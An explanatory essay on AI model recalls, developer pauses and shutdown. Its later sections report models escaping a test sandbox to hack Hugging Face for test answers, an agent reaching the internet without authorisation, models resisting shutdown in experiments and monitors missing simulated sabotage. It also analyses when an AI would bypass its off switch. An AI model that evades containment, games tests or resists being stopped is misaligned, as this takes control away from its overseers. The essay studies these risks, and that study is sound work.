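Doing nothing can also be reasonable. Suppose a business would lose £10,000 a day without its main model, or £180,000 in an 18-day outage. Keeping a tested second supplier ready would avoid that loss but cost £20,000 a year, which is worthwhile only if the business expects such an outage more than once every nine years. A business that expected one every 20 years before June, and one every five years afterwards, would start paying for the second supplier. But if it could fall back on an older model and lose only £1,000 a day,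 the second supplier would still cost more than it saved. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, so many customers were probably in that position.

### Open-weight models as insurance

A business that distrusts the authorities more than it distrusts AI companies has a good reason to use an open-weight model, since no one can switch off its copy. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, recommend such models to governments alongside other protections such as negotiated guarantees of access, computing power shared between neighbouring countries, and ordinary cyber security. They argue that most countries could realistically control how they run and use AI models, but could not afford to train models that match the leading ones.

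Open-weight models have become a more useful protection against recalls as they have improved, but this also makes them more worrying to the officials who order recalls. In July 2026, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. A recall meant to keep hacking tools from foreigners could therefore encourage them to adopt models that no government can recall.

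Open-weight models also carry political risks. Chandler reported in June that the US government was considering blacklisting DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies. People would keep the copies they had already downloaded, but a blacklist could stop companies that do business in the United States from using them. Reports of interest in open-weight models after June do not show how many customers switched to them, or whether those who did were reacting to the recall or to lower prices.

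### What customers spent

Anthropic's revenue roughly indicates whether its customers left. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 per cent more than in the second, and notes that growth had slowed. The recall fell almost entirely within the second quarter. Its immediate effect on sales was probably small, because Fable 5 was so new and customers still had Anthropic's other models.

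Growth slowed in the third quarter, after Fable 5 returned, which is when any loss of trust would mainly have shown up. Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown on strong competition from OpenAI, the poor reception of several of Anthropic's Opus models, and concerns about how Fable handled customers' data. Some people also thought that customers used AI less in the summer. Total revenue doesn't show how much of the slowdown, if any, came from the recall rather than these other causes.

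Sacra, which publishes research on private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent at the end of September. That means the same group of customers, including any who had since left, was spending about nine times what it had spent earlier (the measure usually looks back a year). An increase that large makes a mass departure unlikely. But most of it could have come before June, and customers can spend more with one supplier while also starting to use a second.

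One large customer, the US Defense Department, said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The move followed the president's ban in February, so it does not show that the people using the models had lost confidence in them. Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its prospectus. According to Business Standard, the company warned that the events of February might cause "material revenue losses" and gave the June recall as an example of government action that could harm its reputation if repeated.

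To measure the effect of the recall, researchers would need data on each customer's monthly spending, including spending on rival suppliers. They could then compare customers who started using Fable 5 before 12 June with similar customers who did not, and foreign customers with American ones. If the recall damaged trust in the US government more than trust in Anthropic, foreign customers should have cut their spending on all American models.

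### GPT-4o's removal and return

Businesses mostly want a model that works for their task, but some people become attached to a particular one. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. When OpenAI reversed an update in April 2025 that had made the model too flattering, users lost only a recent change and kept the GPT-4o they knew. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored it. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February.

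*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) studied the #keep4o campaign to save the model. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a smaller OpenAI model to classify the 57,419 that were clear enough. Only 2.3 per cent were mainly about alternatives or how to switch to them.

Users who posted about keeping GPT-4o still trusted the model but had become angry with OpenAI. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28 per cent said that nothing else was as good. Among the posts that made a demand, 42 per cent called for access to be kept or restored, and 46 per cent called for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them.

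People who moved happily to GPT-5 had no reason to post under this hashtag, so the sample cannot show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users. It also does not show whether the protesters cancelled their subscriptions. Wu has so far checked the classification of reasons on 200 posts and found moderate agreement between the models and a human reader, but has not finished checking the figure for alternatives.

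### Whether the protest taught users to protest

When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it may have taught users that it would yield to pressure. The number of posts fits that idea, since it rose quickly after the January announcement and peaked around the February retirement, above the previous August's level.

But the larger protest has at least two other explanations. Users had two weeks' notice in 2026, which gave them time to organise, and they already had a hashtag and a community. They also had more reason to protest, because this time OpenAI was retiring the model for good. A better test would be whether the August protesters acted sooner in January than equally devoted users who had not protested.

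OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested in August, but withdrew it in February despite their protests. Under Laplace's rule, one success and one failure return the estimated chance that a protest works to 1/2, where it started. Users may also have drawn the narrower lesson that protest can win a delay, since GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for about six months after its return. OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time to switch to other models and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

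Restoring a model after protests is riskier if the developer removed it for safety reasons. OpenAI had described GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to produce "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance". The users most harmed by such reliance would probably protest hardest, so a loud protest may be a symptom of the problem the developer was trying to fix. But some protesters had practical reasons, such as work they had built around GPT-4o. A developer could meet their needs with a fixed transition period and a way to export their conversations, without suggesting that the removal was negotiable.

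### When companion services close or change

Companion services, which offer an AI friend or partner, show how sudden changes can affect attached users. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiles 30 cases since 2023 in which a company closed or altered such a service, or a general chatbot that people used as a companion. Companies made half of these changes for safety or regulatory reasons. For example, Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations after legal pressure over the suicide of a 14-year-old user.

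For 19 of the cases, Do and colleagues examined about seven million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to detect language associated with distress and followed three unrelated forums to account for wider trends. After a typical change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 per cent, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5 per cent. If 2 per cent of posts had contained suicidal language before, about 2.2 per cent would have afterwards. The estimate for suicidal language was uncertain enough that there may have been no increase.

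Reactions were worse when the change removed something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself or the ability to talk romantically. After adjusting for earlier levels, the odds of suicidal language were about 46 per cent higher just after these changes than just after others. The odds of lonely language, adjusted the same way, were 49 per cent higher when companies offered no practical help with the transition than when they did. Expressions of stress tended to fade in the following days.

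These figures describe what people wrote in public, not diagnoses, and other events may have contributed to the changes. Do and colleagues usually included a case only if users had objected or the companion had disappeared altogether, so their cases were probably worse than average. The findings still matter for emergencies. A developer that suspects a serious danger may have no time to warn users, but it can let them download their conversations, offer an older version if that is safe, and direct distressed users to help.

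### Whom Chinese users blamed

In China, users lost companions from several companies at once. The government issued rules for human-like AI services on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July, and several large providers withdrew or restricted the characters that users had created. In *When AI Companions Disappear*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 89 discussions on the social network RedNote, with more than 3,400 comments and replies.

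Some users moved their companions to other services by copying over character descriptions and old conversations, though many found the result felt like a stranger. Others cancelled their subscriptions, or kept their original accounts in case the companion came back. Running a model at home offered more control, but one user who was advised to do this said they did not own a computer. The study was not designed to measure how common each response was.

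Users also disagreed about who was responsible. Some blamed the rules or pressure from regulators. Others suspected the companies of using the rules as an excuse to drop unprofitable services or push customers towards paid ones. Users compared companies to support their arguments. After Doubao, a chatbot owned by ByteDance, withdrew its characters, one user argued that the rules could not have required this because other companion services were still running. Another replied that Maoxiang, one of those services, had different safeguards and a different purpose.

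Such comparisons helped users distinguish what a government required from what a company chose, though they did not settle the argument. No other company was under the same order as Anthropic, so Fable 5's users could not see whether another developer would have found a way to keep serving Americans.

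## Developers that halt their own work while rivals continue

When a developer voluntarily halts training or holds back a model, its rivals can keep working and take its customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that industry leaders increasingly agreed that AI might soon have to slow down, but that no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI nevertheless halted parts of its work several times between July and October.

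### The choice between halting and continuing

Suppose two developers of equal size both suspect that their current training could cause a serious accident. Each can halt for a few weeks or continue. Halting costs £10 million in delayed work. If only one halts, it also loses customers worth £30 million to the other. Each developer that continues has a 10 per cent chance of causing an accident that would cost each company £150 million in new restrictions and lost public confidence. Each decision to continue therefore costs each company £15 million on average.

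| One developer's average result | Rival halts | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer halts | Loses £10m | Loses £55m |
| Developer continues | Gains £15m | Loses £30m |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each is £25 million better off if it continues, whatever its rival does, so both continue and lose £30 million each. If both had halted, each would have lost only £10 million.

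A halt may earn trust, but only if outsiders can see it. Customers may prefer a careful supplier, researchers who would have resigned may stay, and officials may be slower to intervene. If that trust is worth more than £25 million, the developer should halt whether or not its rival does. A government could get the same result by making developers expect to lose more than £25 million if they continue.

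Halting can also be in a developer's financial interest if the same two developers expect to face the choice again and can see what the other does. Suppose each halts every time until one of them fails to, after which neither halts again. A developer that breaks this arrangement gains £25 million at once, but is £20 million worse off on every later occasion. If the chance of another occasion is always p, the expected number of later occasions is p/(1 − p). Keeping to the arrangement is worthwhile if 20 × p/(1 − p) is at least 25, so p must be at least 56 per cent. If each developer could detect only half of the other's breaches, p would have to be at least 71 per cent.

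A company that expects to pull decisively ahead soon will not care much about later occasions, so developers that believe they are close to automating AI research have less reason to keep such an arrangement.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

After the June recall, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, its first delay of the summer. Anthropic had just lost Fable 5 for 18 days after refusing to withdraw it, so a delay would have looked minor by comparison. But OpenAI was on good terms with the White House and might have agreed anyway.

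By August, both companies were going through a voluntary federal review whose details the government had not published, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Outsiders therefore cannot be sure how much the review influenced OpenAI's later decisions.

### The summer pause

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, some escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July and said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity".

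Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the incident. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for a model at that level, even if the company has no plans to release it.

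Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended. Many Astra jobs were also waiting for staff to move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

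Astra itself was not delayed for long. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, that the model had reached the Critical level, and described the safeguards for its release. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the model was on sale as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September.

OpenAI wrote that the new security had come at "great cost" but gave no total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Monitoring uses computing power continuously, and OpenAI put the amount at roughly 20 per cent of that used by the inference (running of models) it monitors. If a company monitored a quarter of its inference, this would add 5 per cent to the total. Stopping all inference for two weeks would lose less than 4 per cent of a year's use, so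 a year of monitoring could easily take more computing power than a pause would leave unused.

Under the August rules, the monitoring system was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

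### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training on a search task contacted a public chatbot, although it should have had no internet access. OpenAI had announced new protections less than five weeks earlier, and Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that they had been insufficient.

OpenAI stopped more work this time than in the summer. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying it stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume after confirming it had closed the gap and doing further red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system's defences. It also expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After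 Agents Probed Government Sites*.

On 28 September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

Beaumont called this a delay, but the *Otago Daily Times* headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, described a cancellation. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks afterwards, and related models came out in the meantime. OpenAI's list of safety publications, *Safety*, includes a document on GPT-6.1 Terra dated 26 October.

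Reports disagree about when the pauses began, partly because OpenAI stopped different things at different times.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| July, just after the incident | Frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A review of each kind of work |
| Late July, for two weeks | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
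| 7 August | Astra work that fell short of new security rules | A move to more secure systems |
| Still on hold on 18 August | The largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Better evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
| 20 September to 1 October | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | A confirmed repair and more red-teaming |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | None published |

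Kahn reports that the two-week pause began in late July. OpenAI's August announcement gives the pause's length but not its starting date, so readers could easily assume it began in August.

In November, OpenAI said the later pause had lasted from 20 September to 1 October, but at first it stopped only the affected run. According to an Associated Press report carried by KQED, the decision to halt development came on 25 September, the day OpenAI disclosed the incident. If that is right, the full halt lasted about six days, and OpenAI's 11 days include the time when only one run had stopped.

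### The rules on halting

After these halts, OpenAI began to write procedures for future ones. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments about a system's risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

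OpenAI published firmer rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use the model outside research, and another before public release. If a research model reaches the internet, the monitoring system automatically alerts security staff and pauses the work. Another system, Control Room, can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, frontier research models also stop producing output.

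The 35 seconds are not directly comparable with the 30 minutes that the August rules gave staff to decide whether an alert was real. The more important change is that work now stops when a model reaches the internet, without anyone first having to make that decision. A manager who wants to finish a training run cannot postpone the pause. This reduces the problem of time inconsistency, but OpenAI can still rewrite its rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

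### What rivals did

Rivals had little chance to match OpenAI's two-week pause, because the company announced it only afterwards. Four days before the announcement, Anthropic had argued in a report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards the report described. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests, after the company accidentally gave them internet access.

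Anthropic was putting more effort into testing whether monitors could spot sabotage than into shutting systems down automatically. According to its report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, it ran its monitors ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. A developer can halt only for dangers it notices, so these results give reason to doubt that monitoring made a pause unnecessary, although Anthropic may have improved its monitors since.

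In September, OpenAI disclosed its wider pause while it was still under way, so rivals had about six days to join. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceX do not appear to have publicly announced a matching halt, although on 12 September leaders of all three had called for slower development, according to Isaac's *New York Times* article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026).

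### A credible habit or a cheap signal

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' policies share. OpenAI went beyond a written policy and halted work in the summer of 2026. Forlini reports that it had never done so over safety before.

However, a pause is good evidence of caution only if a less cautious company would have found it too expensive. OpenAI's pauses were short, and it kept selling its products throughout. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to Siddiqui. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training if it can use the idle computers to serve customers. OpenAI also announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives were due to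 meet the president.

OpenAI may also have needed the summer pause to keep its staff. Several senior people working on safety and ethics had recently left. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause, though he also considered it a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. A company that benefits from pausing is more likely to do it again. In the earlier example, keeping researchers could account for part of the £25 million that makes halting worthwhile.

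The later decisions are better evidence that OpenAI has a habit of halting its own work. It stopped more work in September than in the summer, and it announced the pause and the conditions for ending it while the pause was in effect. It probably lost sales as well as research time by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

By Laplace's rule, two pauses after two major incidents would raise the estimated chance of a pause after the next one from 1/2 to 3/4. But the estimate depends on which incidents are counted. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of others, and EconoTimes reports that California sued the company in November over at least 80. Of the incidents OpenAI had reported by late September, all but one took place on or before 20 July, so most were not separate occasions when it knew of a problem and chose to continue.

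The September incident also suggests that OpenAI resumed some work in the summer before its protections were ready. Frequent pauses may mean that a developer is cautious or that it restarts too soon. The lawsuit suggests that the pauses had not earned OpenAI much trust from California's officials.

So far, outsiders have mostly had to rely on OpenAI's own account of when it stopped and restarted. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. These organisations could make future halts easier to verify if OpenAI lets them see the relevant records and publish what they find.

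### Coordinated pausing

Developers that agreed in advance to halt together would avoid the cost of halting alone. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed such a scheme in 2023, when both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and stops publishing related research.
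3. Other developers learn of the result and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of coordinated pausing. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree with one another to pause. They could also all hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. In the strictest version, the law would require the tests and the pauses.

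Unlike a general moratorium, the scheme stops work only after a specific finding. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme does not specify how dangerous a model must be or which other models count as similar, so rivals would have good reason to argue that theirs do not.

OpenAI's Astra announcement of 7 August came close to a trial of the voluntary version. The company tested a model, found that it might be dangerous, told the public and paused some of its work. Rivals knew about the finding, but Anthropic publicly argued that it did not need to pause. Alaga and Schuett had warned that, by default, compliance would depend on developers' goodwill.

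Free-riding gets worse as more companies take part. Suppose the earlier example had five developers, and each that halts loses customers worth £30 million to those that continue. If four halt, the fifth can gain £120 million. After allowing for the risk of an accident and the cost of halting, it is £115 million better off continuing, compared with £25 million with two developers. Alaga and Schuett suggested programmes for whistleblowers and outside investigators who could read documents and interview staff. Binding contracts could also make a company liable for breaking its word.

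Antitrust law is another major obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, which usually hurt customers. A joint decision to delay new models could look much the same. Regulators would have some reason for suspicion, since companies might use safety as an excuse to avoid expensive competition. In the two-developer example, halting together saves each company £20 million compared with continuing together.

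Alaga and Schuett thought that having a third party relay test results could avoid some antitrust concerns, since developers would not have to contact one another directly. A legal duty to pause would deal with the problem more fully, because companies would be obeying the government instead of making a private agreement, and a rival that continued would face a penalty.

### Pacing the Frontier and Amodei's essay

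On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so people could sign without agreeing that a slowdown was already needed.

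A first-day copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A few days later, Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

The statement adds an international effort to the 2023 scheme, which focused on agreements between developers. If the new tools helped countries check one another's AI training, secret breaches would be easier to detect and joint halts easier to sustain.

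Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called for a global pause in June. In August, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its own models. These positions can be consistent, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma can want everyone to halt and still refuse to halt alone.

Dario Amodei went further than the statement in an essay on 12 September, arguing that developers had to slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). He also called for independent auditors to check companies' safety and for global cooperation on rules. Auditors could tell whether a company had complied with a voluntary pause, and common rules could apply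 to rivals that would not agree to one.

Sam Altman supported the essay and had recently told OpenAI's staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed combining joint action by developers with government measures to change developers' incentives and help monitor them. It left detailed proposals on pacing for a later paper.

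Some critics dismissed the idea. The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei the most annoying chief executive in the country. Siddiqui doubted that competitors would agree on a pause, and none visibly joined OpenAI's pause later that month.

Competition with China raises a harder objection. Willison notes that Amodei had warned in the summer about authoritarian governments building more powerful models than the United States. A slowdown that applied only to American companies would make that outcome more likely. Amodei and the signatories can reply that they asked for international action, but that plan depends on cooperation between governments that distrust one another.

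Supporters of OpenAI's summer pause also doubted that such efforts would last. Freedman told Axios that their duration would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was for companies to verify that their models were aligned. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted developers to take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they had to. She argued that pacing does not mean a fixed delay. An auditor could check whether a model met a published standard before training resumed, but could not easily check whether a company had kept a promise to slow down, since nobody knows how fast it would otherwise have gone.

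## AI models that can anticipate being stopped

Users, developers and officials all adjust to past interventions, and a capable AI model might do so too. An AI agent that reads the news, plans ahead and uses a computer could behave differently if it expected someone to switch it off, whereas a bank's loans cannot respond to the prospect of a rescue. Researchers often write that such a system "wants" or "believes" something. Thornley (2024) explains in *The shutdown problem* that this can simply mean the system acts as if it did.

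### How past stops could reach a model

Past stops could affect a model in three ways. It might read, in its instructions or online, that developers have stopped similar systems, and take this into account in its reasoning as it works. During training, developers might reward or penalise what it does around interruptions, leaving it with lasting habits. News reports and forum posts about earlier shutdowns might also enter a later model's training data and shape how it responds to the next shutdown.

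There is some evidence for the effect of reasoning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes experiments in which some leading models avoided shutdown in certain situations, though researchers disagree about whether this shows real resistance or a response to unclear instructions. The models in these experiments had just learned about the stop, so the findings do not show that knowing about earlier stops changes a model's behaviour.

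The evidence about training is limited to mathematical proofs and small simulated worlds, but it is firmer than the argument about training text, which is only an inference from how language models learn. A model trained on many articles calling the June 2026 recall a mistake might treat the next order as a mistake too, or it might learn from the same articles that AI companies comply. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training text includes accounts of past shutdowns, then giving both the same order to stop.

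### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot is considering an action that might help or harm a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to press the switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

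Suppose an action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −15 with probability 0.1, and being stopped is worth zero. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15, or 7.5 on average. Deferring to a person who always judges correctly would be worth 9, because the person would block the action only when it is harmful. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 15, or 7.95.

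| How often the person errs | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.5 | 9 |
| 10% of the time | 7.5 | 7.95 |
| 20% of the time | 7.5 | 6.9 |

The robot does better by deferring as long as the person errs less than one time in seven. At a 10 per cent error rate, a stop raises the chance that the action is harmful from 10 to 50 per cent. Continuing would then lose 2.5 on average, so the robot has good reason to accept the stop. At a 20 per cent error rate, a stop raises the chance of harm only to about 31 per cent. Continuing would still gain about 2.3 on average, so a robot that cared only about helping the person would have a reason to ignore the stop.

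A single mistaken stop can therefore remove the reason to defer. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the person errs 10 per cent of the time and a 30 per cent chance that the person errs 20 per cent of the time. Its average estimate is 13 per cent, so it defers. If it then learns that the person has made one mistake, its estimate rises to 14.6 per cent by Bayes' rule, and acting at once becomes slightly better. The person would then have to make two correct decisions before deferring was worthwhile again. Wrongly allowing a harmful action would have the same effect as wrongly stopping a good one, so lax supervision can also weaken deference.

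A real system would seldom learn whether a stop was mistaken, so it might rely on what others wrote, such as Anthropic's public objections to the June 2026 recall. But a sensible system would not infer from a dispute about export controls that its own user supervises a coding task badly.

### Where the argument for deference fails

The robot in the game defers because it is unsure what the action is worth. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, deferring to someone who sometimes pressed the switch by mistake could only make things worse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers a system that treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention only as interference that corrects nothing.

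Designers cannot solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible, because it could not then choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also accept that some people should not have an off switch, such as an unaccompanied toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. The car has a clear task, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

The example with a fixed error rate simplifies their model of human mistakes, in which people err less when more is at stake. In that model, someone who wrongly stopped the +10 action 10 per cent of the time would wrongly allow the −15 action only about 4 per cent of the time, so deferring to them is worth about 8.05. Deferring to someone who wrongly stopped the +10 action 20 per cent of the time is worth about 7.03, still less than acting at once.

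The game also assumes that asking the person has no downside. In the example with 10 per cent errors, deferring gains only 0.45, so the robot would have no reason to ask if the delay lost more than that. The game further assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about what is best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there were other sources, a robot might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself whether to stop.

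*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. Each combination is equally likely.

| User's system | Value of running old-style code | Value of running new-style code |
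|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code. So with old-style code the assistant bypasses the off switch, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same result. Garber and colleagues also found cases where the assistant deferred less when the user had more information, or when the two could exchange a limited amount of information.

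The most important assumption in the off-switch game is that the machine is trying to help. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to other beliefs and other kinds of human error, but its robot still aims to do what is best for the person. Developers do not know how closely a trained model's goals match that aim. Even a well-meaning model may have to choose between obeying people and helping them. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others showing that when people are not perfectly rational, a machine that understands what they want can serve them better by sometimes disobeying.

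### Learning as if interruptions would not recur

A system can learn to avoid being shut down without reasoning about its off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time it takes to go out. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

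Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Two standard learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. Q-learning calculates this as if the robot will always take the best available action next, whatever it actually does. Sarsa uses the action the robot really takes next, even if an interruption forces it, so its estimates are lower for actions that tend to lead to interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning meets their goal but Sarsa does not. They fixed Sarsa by making it use the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

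In one example, each reward counts half as much as the one before. One task is worth 2 in total if nobody interrupts it, and another, which nobody ever interrupts, is worth 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the first task is worth at most 1.75. A robot that takes interruptions into account switches to the second task and so escapes human control, while a safely interruptible robot stays with the first.

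These guarantees have conditions that would be awkward in an emergency. The button must sometimes fail early in training, because constant interruptions could keep the robot from exploring enough to learn its task. The chance that the button works then rises towards 100 per cent. Orseau and Armstrong also did not know whether the result could be extended to policy search, which adjusts a system's behaviour directly without first estimating the value of each action. Developers often train language models with such methods.

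A robot that ignores past interruptions also learns no caution from them. This is fine in the warehouse example, where the designers have set the rewards correctly and the rain is only a nuisance. But developers usually stop a model in an emergency because something has gone wrong with it, and they want its behaviour to change. If the model ignores interruptions, they would have to correct it separately.

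Orseau and Armstrong left the further problem of planned stops for later work. A system that will be switched off at 2 a.m. should save its work first, so it needs to prepare for the stop without trying to prevent it.

### Making a system indifferent to its off switch

Designers could also compensate a system for being stopped. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Armstrong imagined an AI guarded by someone with a finger on a detonator. A very intelligent AI might try to seize the detonator, but it would have no reason to if it were indifferent to the outcome. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues developed the idea in *Corrigibility* (2015), which defines a system as corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down.

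Suppose a system expects 100 points if it keeps running and 20 if someone shuts it down. Designers can make it indifferent to shutdown by adding 80 points to the value it places on being shut down. The amount has to be exact, because with 79 points the system would still gain by preventing shutdown, and with 81 it would gain by getting someone to shut it down.

Even exact compensation gives the system no reason to protect the shutdown button. If the button broke, the system would not spend one point's worth of effort repairing it, and it would disable the button if doing so saved a point. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible system to repair its safety measures, avoid deceiving its programmers and remain correctable as it changed. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

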